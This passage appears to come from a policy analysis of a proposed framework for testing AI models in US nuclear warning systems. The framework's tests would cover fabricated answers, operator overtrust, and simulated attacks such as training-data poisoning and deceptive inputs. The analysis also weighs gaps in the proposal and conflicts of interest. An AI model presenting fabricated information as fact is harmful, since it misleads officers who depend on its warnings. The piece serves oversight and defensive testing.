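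Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the agency that looks after the warheads would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would carry it out. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defense and energy officials decide what the nuclear forces need. The council currently has no members whose job is AI.

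The assessments would cover three dangers. Testers would measure how often a model presents fabricated information as fact, using data like those it would receive in service. They would observe whether operators trust the model too readily when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system as an enemy might, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

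This would fill some gaps, including the lack of agreed guidance raised at the federation's 2025 workshop. The tests with tired operators would be especially useful, because a medical-style plan concentrates on the model, and an officer who always accepts the model's answer adds no protection. Hays also warns that human oversight often breaks down under time pressure, which exercises can test without data from real attacks.

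The proposal would still have other gaps. Its tests for made-up answers are better suited to models that write text than to a plume detector. Its simulated attacks would draw on a "range of known attacks", so they would not cover a method an enemy has kept secret. It also has no procedure for later updates, so a model could pass the assessment in its first version and be quite different after three rounds of retraining. The medical plan could help here by listing which updates may go ahead after routine tests and which require a new assessment.

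Under the proposal, Strategic Command would also help assess systems that it wants to use, which is a conflict of interest. The warhead laboratories have the same conflict, which is why the law brings in experts from rival laboratories to review their work. Warning models would need similar reviewers, with full access to the data and no stake in the delivery date.
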